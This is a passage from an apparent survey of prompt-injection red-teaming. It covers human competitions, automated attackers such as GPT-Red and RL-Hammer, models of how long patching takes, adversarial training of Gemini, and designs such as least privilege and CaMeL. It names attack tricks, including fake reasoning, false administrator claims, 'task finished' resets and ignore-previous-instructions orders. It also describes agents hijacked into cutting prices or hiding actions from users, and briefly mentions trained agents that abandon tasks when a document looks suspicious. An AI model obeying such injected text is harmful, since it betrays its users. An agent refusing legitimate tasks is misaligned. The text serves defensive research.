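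Some flaws had little to do with the model. An AI video-processing service used an outdated component, and the team found that a specially made video file could give an attacker access to the company's internal network. Testers who only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them, and they cite Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing study as evidence. This is a sensible priority, but the team's idea of an attacker comes partly from the same sparse records that everyone else uses. The team's success with simple techniques shows that they work, but it doesn't show that criminals prefer them.

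The team also imitates people who mean no harm, such as a distressed user who asks a chatbot for advice. This is worthwhile because most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected involved no attacker.

Microsoft built a free program called PyRIT to speed up red-teaming. It produces variations of a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider people essential, partly because a language model is an unreliable judge of specialised medical or chemical advice. They describe five cases in some detail but do not say how many flaws the team found in total, or how many of them Microsoft fixed, a job that belongs to its product teams.

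### Bounties and open competitions

A company can also pay outsiders through a bug bounty, usually rewarding only the first person who reports each flaw. Bounty hunters have little reason to write up failed attempts, so bounties mostly produce reports of successful attacks.

An open competition can record failed attacks as well as successful ones, because contestants work on the organiser's platform. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early example, in which 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for ten challenges.

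*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger test of AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios.

In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task and about to read an email, file or web page. The contestant wrote part of that material. The attack succeeded if the text made the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide that action from the user in its final message. In one scenario, for example, the text had to make an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

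After removing duplicates, Gray Swan counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite these low rates, contestants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. The number of successes rose at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, which suggests that contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

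Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Developers can therefore learn a lot about weak models from attacks on strong ones, but little the other way around.

Some of this transfer may come from contestants who found a text that worked on one model and adapted it for others. Success also depended partly on luck, because each attack had only one run per model and some successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

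A few people supplied a large share of the ideas. One contestant told the agent, in 63 nearly identical texts, that it was in a simulation with a control panel. These texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without this contestant, the competition might have missed a weakness that many models share.

Most of the successful attacks are not public. Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and on models with downloadable weights, and gave everything to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It published only 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model. Withholding the rest makes it harder for criminals to copy them, but it also prevents a small company that builds an assistant on one of these models from examining them, though the company can ask Gray Swan to run the full test.

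Gray Swan held another round of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and more in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. With frequent rounds that use new scenarios and models, the test goes out of date more slowly than a fixed benchmark.

### How an automated red team learns

Google DeepMind (2025) described searching for injections by hand as slow and inefficient, especially when models change quickly, and built an automated system to attack Gemini. Like adaptive attackers, such systems work in a loop in which a model writes an attack, a judge scores the result, and the system builds on the attacks that scored well. Search improves the text of an attack for one target, while reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, so what it learns from earlier targets carries over to the next.

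In a common form of reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a batch of texts for the same scenario. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write texts like those that scored best.

In automated red-teaming, judging whether an attack succeeded is often the hard part. Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, presented what they called the first automated red team for indirect prompt injection. The same answer can be correct for one user and a sign of a successful injection for another, so no single rule could judge every case. The researchers had a language model write separate scoring rules for each attack. They also used an attacker model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse to attack.

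*Learning to Inject* (2026) points out another problem with scoring. A model may become more willing to obey an injection and still use the wrong tool. An attacker rewarded for signs of willingness may therefore improve its score without reaching its goal.

RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) and PISmith (2026) both train an attacking model to succeed as often as possible. Strong defences make this difficult because successes are so rare. If one text in 1,000 works and the attacker writes 16 for each scenario, about 98% of batches will contain no success. A judge that reports only success or failure gives the attacker nothing to learn from those batches. PISmith is designed to cope with such rare rewards.

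*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a comparison in which PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, so the gap might differ on a stronger one.

OpenAI's GPT-Red trains on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a process called self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models learn at the same time. One round works roughly like this:

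1. The training software picks a task, a defending model, a goal for the attacker and a place where it may write, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text in that place. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, within a limited number of trials. It can often see what the defender did and how probable each word of the response was.
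3. GPT-Red submits its final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing a file that a real outsider could not reach, GPT-Red gets no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
5. Training updates both models.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as it used on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to plant text that imitated the defender's reasoning, and the defender treated that text as reasoning it had already produced.

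Human contestants had also used this trick, fake reasoning, in nearly 14,000 entries to Gray Swan's competition, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. This makes it more likely that real attackers could find it too.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false information that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. The people in Cisco Talos's logs made similar false claims of authority.

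### Why automated attackers settle on a few tricks

Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat itself. Suppose an attacker uses two tricks equally often, and trick A works 30% of the time and trick B 20%. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies a trick's share of attempts by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After ten rounds, the attacker uses A about 98% of the time, even though B may work in scenarios where A fails.

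Several attackers have narrowed in this way. Damianakis and Psounis report that RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern, and that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples it learns from. GPT-Red also narrowed in early experiments with a single defending model. A narrow attacker is a particular concern when developers retrain their models on its attacks.

Whether rewarding variety solves this problem depends on how the software measures it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both check that their attacks differ in wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers found that it earned its reward for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick. In the comparison with Qwen3-4B, the researchers found that both tools' collections of successful attacks stopped becoming much more varied early in training.

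OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to adapt to its target. But Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of its attacks mainly by reading them.

Google changed the reward for its red-teaming system. Damianakis and Psounis describe how the system in the Gemini 4 safety report is rewarded for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, but not for new wordings. For example, if an attacker has already succeeded by posing as the user's boss, posing as the boss in capital letters would earn no extra reward, but disguising the instruction as an error message from a tool might.

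It is hard to decide what counts as a new technique. The person and the language model that labelled attacks for PIAtlas often disagreed about which techniques a text used. A judge that makes similar mistakes might reward a known technique that has only been changed superficially, and the attacker would then learn to produce more of these variations. Google has not published its list of strategies or how many of them the system covered, so outsiders can't tell how well the reward works.

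Zorz describes a similar system called PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. A new technique that fails earns no extra reward, so techniques that need a lot of refinement may still get too little attention. AutoPI avoids this by trying every technique on a list, but it can't find techniques that aren't on the list.

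### Whether programs now beat people

In earlier tests, people clearly did better than automated attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to jailbreak four defences, at least three of them built on Llama 3, an older Meta model. The red-teamers succeeded with 52% to 88% of 240 harmful requests, depending on the defence. The researchers also attacked three of the defences with six automated programs, and the red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the programs combined.

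The comparison was uneven because people could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed in one message. It still showed that results from automated attacks can be a poor guide to how a defence will do against people. Automated attacks had a 0% success rate against the fourth defence in its developers' own tests, but people broke it 70% of the time.

People also did better than an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest, even though their attacks counted only if the agent also completed the user's task. The automated attacks did not have to meet this condition.

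GPT-Red reversed the result when Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without practising on the target, did about as well as the average human contestant, and GPT-Red did much better than both. However, the contestants ranged from beginners to experts, and GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's past models, possibly including GPT-5.1.

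Dziemian and colleagues describe their competition's success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection, because the contestants had more information than most attackers would. GPT-Red's result shows that the bound holds only for attackers with similar skill, since an attacker with less information but a better method could succeed more often.

GPT-Red also got its goal and the place to write its attack from the people who built each test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Microsoft's outdated video component is an example, since a program that only rewrites emails would never have found it. An automated red team is most useful once people have worked out where an attacker could get in.

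### How closely red teams resemble attackers

Contestants don't face the risks that real attackers face if they fail, and prizes encourage behaviour that has no equivalent in crime. For example, Nasr and colleagues' contest paid for the shortest successful text, but a criminal gains little by making a working injection a few words shorter. Criminals care more about how much money an attack will make, so they may ignore a weakness that wins a prize.

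Red teams often have less time than a determined attacker. Li and colleagues gave each red-teamer at most 30 minutes per request. They dropped the limit for questions about dangerous biology because the red-teamers had no technical training in the subject and found the questions too hard to finish in time. A state-backed group could spend months on a target and hire a biologist. But most attackers may be less patient than the red-teamers, and some of the people in Talos's logs repeated themselves after a refusal.

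Red teams usually have more access than attackers. Gray Swan's contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Red teams can make their results easier to interpret by testing several levels of access. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attacker that sees only the text of a model's answers, and another that also sees the model's output probabilities.

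Red teams must obey laws that criminals can ignore. A company can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but generally not on another company's email service or on customers who have not agreed to take part. Testers therefore use mock emails and websites. Gray Swan's contestants did not have to get their text past a spam filter or persuade anyone to open a file.

Language and culture also affect what a team tries. Li and colleagues' red-teamers were all American or Canadian native English speakers with university degrees. The people Talos observed included French and Spanish speakers. Microsoft's team tested one of its models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. All four languages are widely used, so the result may not hold for languages with much less training data. The team itself used one such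 language to discover a system's internal functions.

These differences can make a red team stronger than a real attacker in some ways and weaker in others. Gray Swan's contest probably overestimates what an ordinary criminal could do with one email, because the contestants knew so much about the target. But it may also miss an attack that a patient criminal could carry out with a stolen account.

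### Security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases from the AI industry and the research literature and found that people disagreed about what red-teaming meant and what role it should have in regulation. They considered it valuable, but warned that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a display of safety that provides little protection. They wrote a list of questions to guide future exercises.

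Suppose a developer announces that 50 experts spent 1,000 hours attacking its new model and found no serious problems. Readers can't tell whether the experts tested the product that customers will use, which techniques they tried or what they counted as serious. The developer could also have chosen experts who knew little about the most likely attacks.

For each of their five cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft record the system, the person they were imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the possible harm, and refer to MITRE's catalogue of techniques where they can. They suggest that other teams adapt this format, but in 2025 they still listed how to standardise red-teaming as an open question.

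Dziemian and colleagues published the number of attempts in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, how they judged success, and software that lets other people attack the same scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the competition's benchmark in their safety reports.

Even so, developers' results on this benchmark may not be comparable. Anthropic and Google use a static evaluation that replays a fixed set of attacks from the competition, while OpenAI also has GPT-Red write new attacks for the same scenarios. To allow comparison, developers would need to state which attacks they used and how many attempts they allowed.

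Another weakness is a lack of independence. Some of the competition's sponsors develop the models it tested, and their employees helped write the paper. Two government institutes were also involved and received all the data, which makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. Outsiders have no similar check on GPT-Red because OpenAI has not released its code. OpenAI has a good reason to keep a powerful attacking program private, but readers therefore have to trust the company's account of what it can do.

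Feffer and Sinha's criticism therefore applies less to prompt injection than it did in 2024, but readers would still learn very little from an announcement like the one about the 50 experts. The next improvement would be to test complete products with their filters switched on. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a three-week public bug bounty, which Reflection was sponsoring with other developers, for indirect prompt injection against agents as companies deploy them.

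## Training and patching against the attacks that are found

When a red team finds an attack, the developer can train the model to resist it or change the software around the model. Repeating this should shrink the knowledge gap, but whether it can close the gap depends on how widely defenders search and whether the fix for one attack also stops others they have not found.

### How long it takes to fix everything

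Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long finding and fixing would take under favourable conditions. A system has N possible attacks, and the defenders work in rounds. The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- In every round, the defenders have at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works.
- They repair every attack they find before the next round.
- No later change undoes a repair.

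An attack then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most N times this, which is no more than N × e^(−εt). If the defenders accept a risk δ of leaving something open, the following number of rounds is enough:

t = ln(N/δ) / ε

For 1,000 attacks and a 5% risk, ln(1,000/0.05) is about 9.9, so 991 rounds are enough if ε is 0.01, and 9,904 if ε is 0.001.

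The number of attacks has little effect on how many rounds the defenders need. Going from a thousand attacks to a million raises the number of rounds from 991 to 1,682. But ε has to hold for every attack, even the one they are least likely to find. If that attack has a 0.001 chance of being found in each round, they need about 3,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of finding it, however quickly they find the other 999.

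### Where the assumptions fail

An attack that nobody looks for has an ε of zero, so defenders won't find it however many rounds they run. A team that only sends prompts will never find a flaw like the outdated video component that Microsoft's red team discovered. Defenders also can't measure ε for an attack they haven't thought of, so they can't use the formula to decide when to stop.

The chance of finding an attack may also fall over time, for example when a company tests hard before a launch and then moves its staff to other work. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defenders will still find the attack eventually if their chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/t from the second round on, the sum grows without limit, so they are certain to find the attack. If the chance is 1/t², the sum is finite, and the defenders have a 50% chance of never finding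 it.

Repairs don't always work either. If only half of them do, and the failed ones cause no harm, the defenders need 1,981 rounds instead of 991. If old repairs can stop working, the defenders may never finish. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance per round of working again. In the long run, about 91 out of 1,000 attacks are open at any time, and further rounds do not lower that number.

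Training can cause such losses. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case Anthropic reported about its own model. Training it to recognise injections in the output of software tools improved its defences against them, but made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every new version must block, so that testers notice if an earlier fix has been lost. The collection should also contain harmless inputs that the new version must let through, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass. Retesting each attack once is not enough, because an attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing a single retest. Testers would have to run such an attack 29 times to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

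### New features keep adding attacks

New features also make new attacks possible. When Slack AI began to search uploaded files, outsiders gained a possible new way to attack it. Longer input limits have the same effect. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the behaviour that the model's safeguards should prevent. These demonstrations would not fit if the model accepted only short prompts.

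Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for a list of attacks that grows without end. If each attack has some fixed chance of discovery per round once it becomes possible, the defenders will eventually patch every attack on the list, but there may never be a time when they have patched them all.

Suppose new features add ten attacks per round and ε is 0.01. Each attack stays open for 100 rounds on average, so the number of open attacks settles at about 1,000. The defenders eventually fix every attack, but an attacker still has about 1,000 to choose from at any time. To halve that number, the defenders would have to find attacks twice as fast or the company would have to add features half as fast.

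### Repairs that cover a family of attacks

So far each repair has stopped a single attack, but a good repair may stop many, because different texts often exploit the same weakness. Majumdar and Chavan compare the two cases with a simple search that picks one attack at random in each round, including attacks the defenders have already stopped. If 1,000 attacks each need their own repair, it takes 7,485 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into 20 families of 50, and one repair covers a whole family, it takes 72.

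No realistic increase in testing could save as much time. However, a family of attacks that the search rarely reaches would still take a long time to repair. The calculation also assumes that a repair covers the whole family, and experiments on this give mixed results.

### When more attacks made a weaker defence

The study behind PIPETTE, the red-teaming system that rewards new techniques, compared the attacks produced by two older tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith had broken about twice as many practice tasks as RL-Hammer. According to Zorz, PISmith's collection contained 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer's contained 4,282. The researchers retrained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on each collection, then attacked both versions with three methods not used in their training.

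The larger collection of attacks, PISmith's, produced the weaker defence. The most successful of the three methods hijacked the version trained on it in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with at most 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

These percentages stand for 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and a gap of eight tasks could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation, though, because the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary task would fail.

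The researchers think repetition is at least partly to blame, because both tools tended to reuse tricks that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Repetition explains well why thousands of extra attacks would add little protection, but it explains less clearly why they would leave the model worse off. The model may have learned to look for the particular wording of the tricks PISmith used most, or RL-Hammer's tricks may have happened to be closer to the three test methods.

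### Variety of attacks

Training a model on known attacks can protect it unevenly. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on standard attacks and new ones from RL-Hammer. Most of the new attacks followed two templates. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

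This rise is evidence that narrow training leaves gaps, as Damianakis and Psounis say, but the training did help against unseen attacks on average (second row of the table). The adaptive attack is an evolutionary search, tested on 40 vulnerable cases.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unseen fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
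| Trained on the attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained on the attacks, with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The narrow collection made the model safer overall, but slightly more vulnerable to one family of attacks and noticeably worse at its intended task. A developer who checked only the average would have missed the increased vulnerability.

He and colleagues then changed how RL-Hammer earned its reward. A language model described the strategy behind each attack in a sentence or two. Software compared these descriptions and worked out a small set of basic strategies that, in combination, accounted for most of them. One is to pretend that the current task is finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's demand as a to-do item. An attack that the set explained poorly earned a higher reward, and successful ones could add new strategies to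 the set.

The researchers split the training into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the extra reward, the success rate of an unseen attack rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. This drop is encouraging, but the run with the reward started with a much higher success rate, and the two runs finished only five percentage points apart.

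*Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper on jailbreaks by Dabas and colleagues, separates the variety of attacks used in training from their quantity. The two are easily confused, since a tool that finds more kinds of attack may simply find more attacks. The paper treats a jailbreak as a combination of skills, much as He and colleagues later treated injections. According to Damianakis and Psounis, models trained on the same amount of data resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the data covered more of these skills. If new attacks are mostly new combinations of old skills, a defender could prepare for many of them without having seen them, but not for attacks that depend on a new skill.

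Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI to supply varied attacks for this kind of training, but they have not yet trained a model on its output. No one has tested whether attacks spread across their 34 techniques would make a model more robust than the same number of attacks drawn from fewer techniques.

The last row of He and colleagues' table complicates the argument for training on varied attacks. The model in that row trained on the same narrow collection, but it also learned to reason before each action about whether the action followed from the user's request. The added reasoning cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%.

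PIPETTE combines both ideas, so its results can't show how much each one contributes. Standard attacks succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their injections around 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 hard cases. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%. Agents trained on attacks in the usual way can instead learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the user's task along with the attacker's.

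### Google's experience with Gemini

Google trained Gemini 2.5, its main model of 2025, on attacks that its automated red team had found. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how the team first wrote a wide range of realistic conversations involving different tools and private information. Automated attackers then searched for planted texts that made the model leak the information, and another program used the successful texts to write thousands more.

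The team also needed examples of good behaviour, so they added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. They kept the answers in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked, then trained Gemini 2.5 on them.

The training data included attacks that misused an email tool but none that misused a calendar tool. The table compares Gemini 2.5 with its predecessor when adaptive attackers tried to steal a passport number through each tool. TAP and Actor Critic produce injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens.

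| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six success rates fell from 89% to 42%. Protection against random-looking strings carried over completely to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP hardly did, even though the attack was much the same and only the tool had changed.

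Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have limited the improvement against attacks in ordinary language. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions more closely. The two versions of Gemini differ in much more than this training, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much the training helped.

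A static evaluation alone would have made the new model look far more robust. Before the adaptive tests, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on the old model and 18% on the new one. They write that stopping there would have led them to the wrong conclusion. Retraining makes this mistake more likely because the new model has learned to resist the old attacks.

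The warning that helped to create the training data was also a strong defence on its own. It cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 with the calendar tool from 100% to 10.8%, whereas training without the warning left the rate at 94.6%. Gemini 2.5 with the warning had the lowest rate, 6.2%. But the warning would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

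Adversarial training did not make Gemini noticeably less useful. At its release, one version of Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking of chatbots. Earlier academic work had often found that adversarial training lowers ordinary performance, as it did for image classifiers, but Shi and colleagues argue that a developer can avoid this with enough effort. They still don't think training alone can solve the problem, because nobody can list every possible attack.

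Developers seem to have made considerable progress since then. Damianakis and Psounis ran adaptive attacks against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted nearly all of them. They regard training against injections as the base layer of protection in such models, but their results can't show whether that protection is broad or happens to cover only the techniques these attackers favoured.

### When protection carries over to unseen attacks

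Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when a defender can expect training against one set of attacks to help against a larger set. In their image classification setting, the defender trains against a set S of alterations, such as small changes to each pixel. The attacker uses a set T, which contains S plus other alterations, such as slightly bending the image.

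The answer depends on how much the model's internal description of an image changes under attack. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and bases its decision on them. For each image, Dai and colleagues take the two permitted alterations whose features are furthest apart and measure the distance between them. The average of this distance over all images is the variation, V. If L is the model's average loss under the worst permitted attack, then:

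L(T) − L(S) ≤ c × V(T)

The constant c depends on how sharply the decision and the loss respond to changes in the features. If no attack in T changes the features much, unseen attacks can't do much more damage than familiar ones.

The developer can't calculate V(T), because T is unknown. But for some kinds of model and attack, V(T) has an upper bound that depends only on V(S) and falls towards zero as V(S) does. The developer can then reduce the effect of unseen attacks by keeping the features steady under the known ones. Dai and colleagues prove that such a bound exists for simple linear models when S and T both consist of limited changes to the pixels. Such a bound doesn't always exist. For example, if S contains only the unaltered image, V(S) is zero for every model, and the developer learns nothing about attacks.

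They tested the idea by adding a penalty for variation to ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they attacked each model with several kinds of alteration and counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The penalty raised the share of correct pictures from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%.

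That is a fivefold improvement, but the model still failed on about seven pictures out of eight and lost a tenth of its ordinary accuracy. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very loose and that they don't know whether the ceiling exists for neural networks in general. They did find a consistent relationship between V(S) and V(T) in several hundred versions of one network.

The theory helps explain the results for language models, although nobody has proved that it applies to them. Protection against known attacks can extend to unknown ones if both disturb the model in related ways. Two random-looking strings probably disturb it in related ways, even when they target different tools. An order to ignore previous instructions and a polite note from a supposed colleague may have much less in common.

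### How fast to repair

If training can't cover every attack in advance, a company can also try to repair quickly after an attack appears. Majumdar and Chavan's investment game shows what this speed is worth. The defender pays for two things: a rate m at which it finds a weakness before the attacker does, and a rate μ at which it repairs the weakness after a break-in. If the attacker then searches as hard as is most profitable, the chance of a break-in is:

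p = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

If mμ is at least θ, the attacker does best not to search, and p is zero. θ is the attacker's gain per day of access, multiplied by the productivity of the search and divided by the cost of the search.

In Majumdar and Chavan's example, θ is 4. When m and μ are both 1, break-ins occur half the time. Doubling both rates deters the attacker completely, as does quadrupling the repair rate μ while leaving m unchanged. Faster repairs deter the attacker by reducing the gain from each break-in. But if new tools halve the cost of searching, θ rises to 8, and a defender who had just reached the old threshold faces break-ins 29% of the time.

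Deterrence may cost more than it saves. In the same example, each unit of time the attacker has access costs the defender 8 units of money. Full deterrence is worth buying only if raising m by one costs no more than 1, or raising μ by one costs no more than 0.25. If those prices are 1.5 and 2 respectively, the defender does best to buy some of each and accept a break-in one time in three, which still cuts the expected time under attack from 0.5 to about 0.2.

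These figures are invented, and a real company would have trouble replacing them with real ones, because θ depends on what the attacker gains and spends. The game also assumes that the attacker's gain grows with time. That may be true of a ransomware gang or someone running programs on a hijacked model, but someone who wants a single file and gets it in the first minute loses nothing when the company fixes the flaw an hour later.

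### Rapid response

In rapid response, defenders wait for the first sighting of a new attack, then try to block it and its variants quickly. Google describes such a process for Workspace, its office software. Staff generate synthetic variants of each new attack, retrain the filters on some of them, and test the retrained filters on the rest. They also revise the instructions for the language models that help screen content.

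Variants of one attack resemble each other, so this check mainly shows whether a filter detects reworded versions of the same trick. That is useful because attackers often reuse tricks. But the check reveals little about whether the filter would detect a different trick, for the same reason that the replayed attacks revealed little about Gemini 2.5.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the attack. Suppose a prompt injection hijacks the assistants of 100 customers a day, the first report comes after 20 days, and the patch takes another five, so 2,500 customers are affected. Patching in one day instead of five would spare 400 of them, while getting the first report after ten days instead of 20 would spare 1,000. Many companies do not monitor their models or filter prompts, so they would probably gain more from better detection than from faster patches.

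Fixing a weakness after criminals have exploited it comes too late for the first victims, so developers also try to find attacks before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated red team to find and patch ways of hijacking the company's browser agent before criminals use them. Wallace and colleagues likewise present GPT-Red as a way to fix weaknesses before a model's wider release. This approach works to the extent that the red team finds the same attacks as criminals.

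A company that patches within a day has little time to check whether the patch has weakened an earlier one or started blocking harmless emails. Software can rerun a stored collection of attacks and harmless messages overnight, but a reliable result requires running each attack dozens of times, and the collection grows with every new attack found.

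## Defences that do not need to recognise the attack

Training and patching work best against attacks that resemble ones somebody has already found. A designer can instead assume that some unknown attack will succeed, and limit the damage it can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP expects in its 2026 list that attackers will eventually bypass the model's boundary between instructions and data, and advises developers to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

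*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a strict version of this rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it recommends agents with narrower jobs.

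Consider an email assistant that can search a mailbox, read messages and send them. Its user asks it to find Bob's address in the inbox and send him the notes from Monday's meeting. An attacker has sent the user three emails. The first contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, the second contains a false address for Bob, and the third contains a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. Suppose no filter catches these emails and the model treats all three as trustworthy.

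### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. If the user only wants email summaries, the assistant doesn't need to be able to send email. Without that ability, it can't forward the inbox to an attacker, however the attacker words the instruction. This holds as long as software outside the model enforces the restriction and the assistant has no other way to send data out.

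Least privilege helps less when the task involves sending email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant allowed to send email can still leak data in a plausible-looking message.

A designer can also choose the agent's tools separately for each task. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence in which a language model reads the user's request and removes every tool it considers unnecessary before the agent starts work. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 30.7% to 7.6%, and the agent completed about as many tasks under attack as without the defence. The defence works badly when the agent can only learn which tools it needs from what it reads during the task. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents with this defence completed fewer than one in five ordinary tasks.

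### Separating the plan from the emails

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the request about Bob, the steps would be:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts Bob's address and sends him the notes.
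2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

The instruction to forward the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which can't add a step to the program. The false address is harder to stop, because the program needs an address and the quarantined model may return the wrong one. CaMeL therefore adds labels to an earlier two-model design by Willison, so that a policy can refuse to send the notes to an address that came from a stranger's email.

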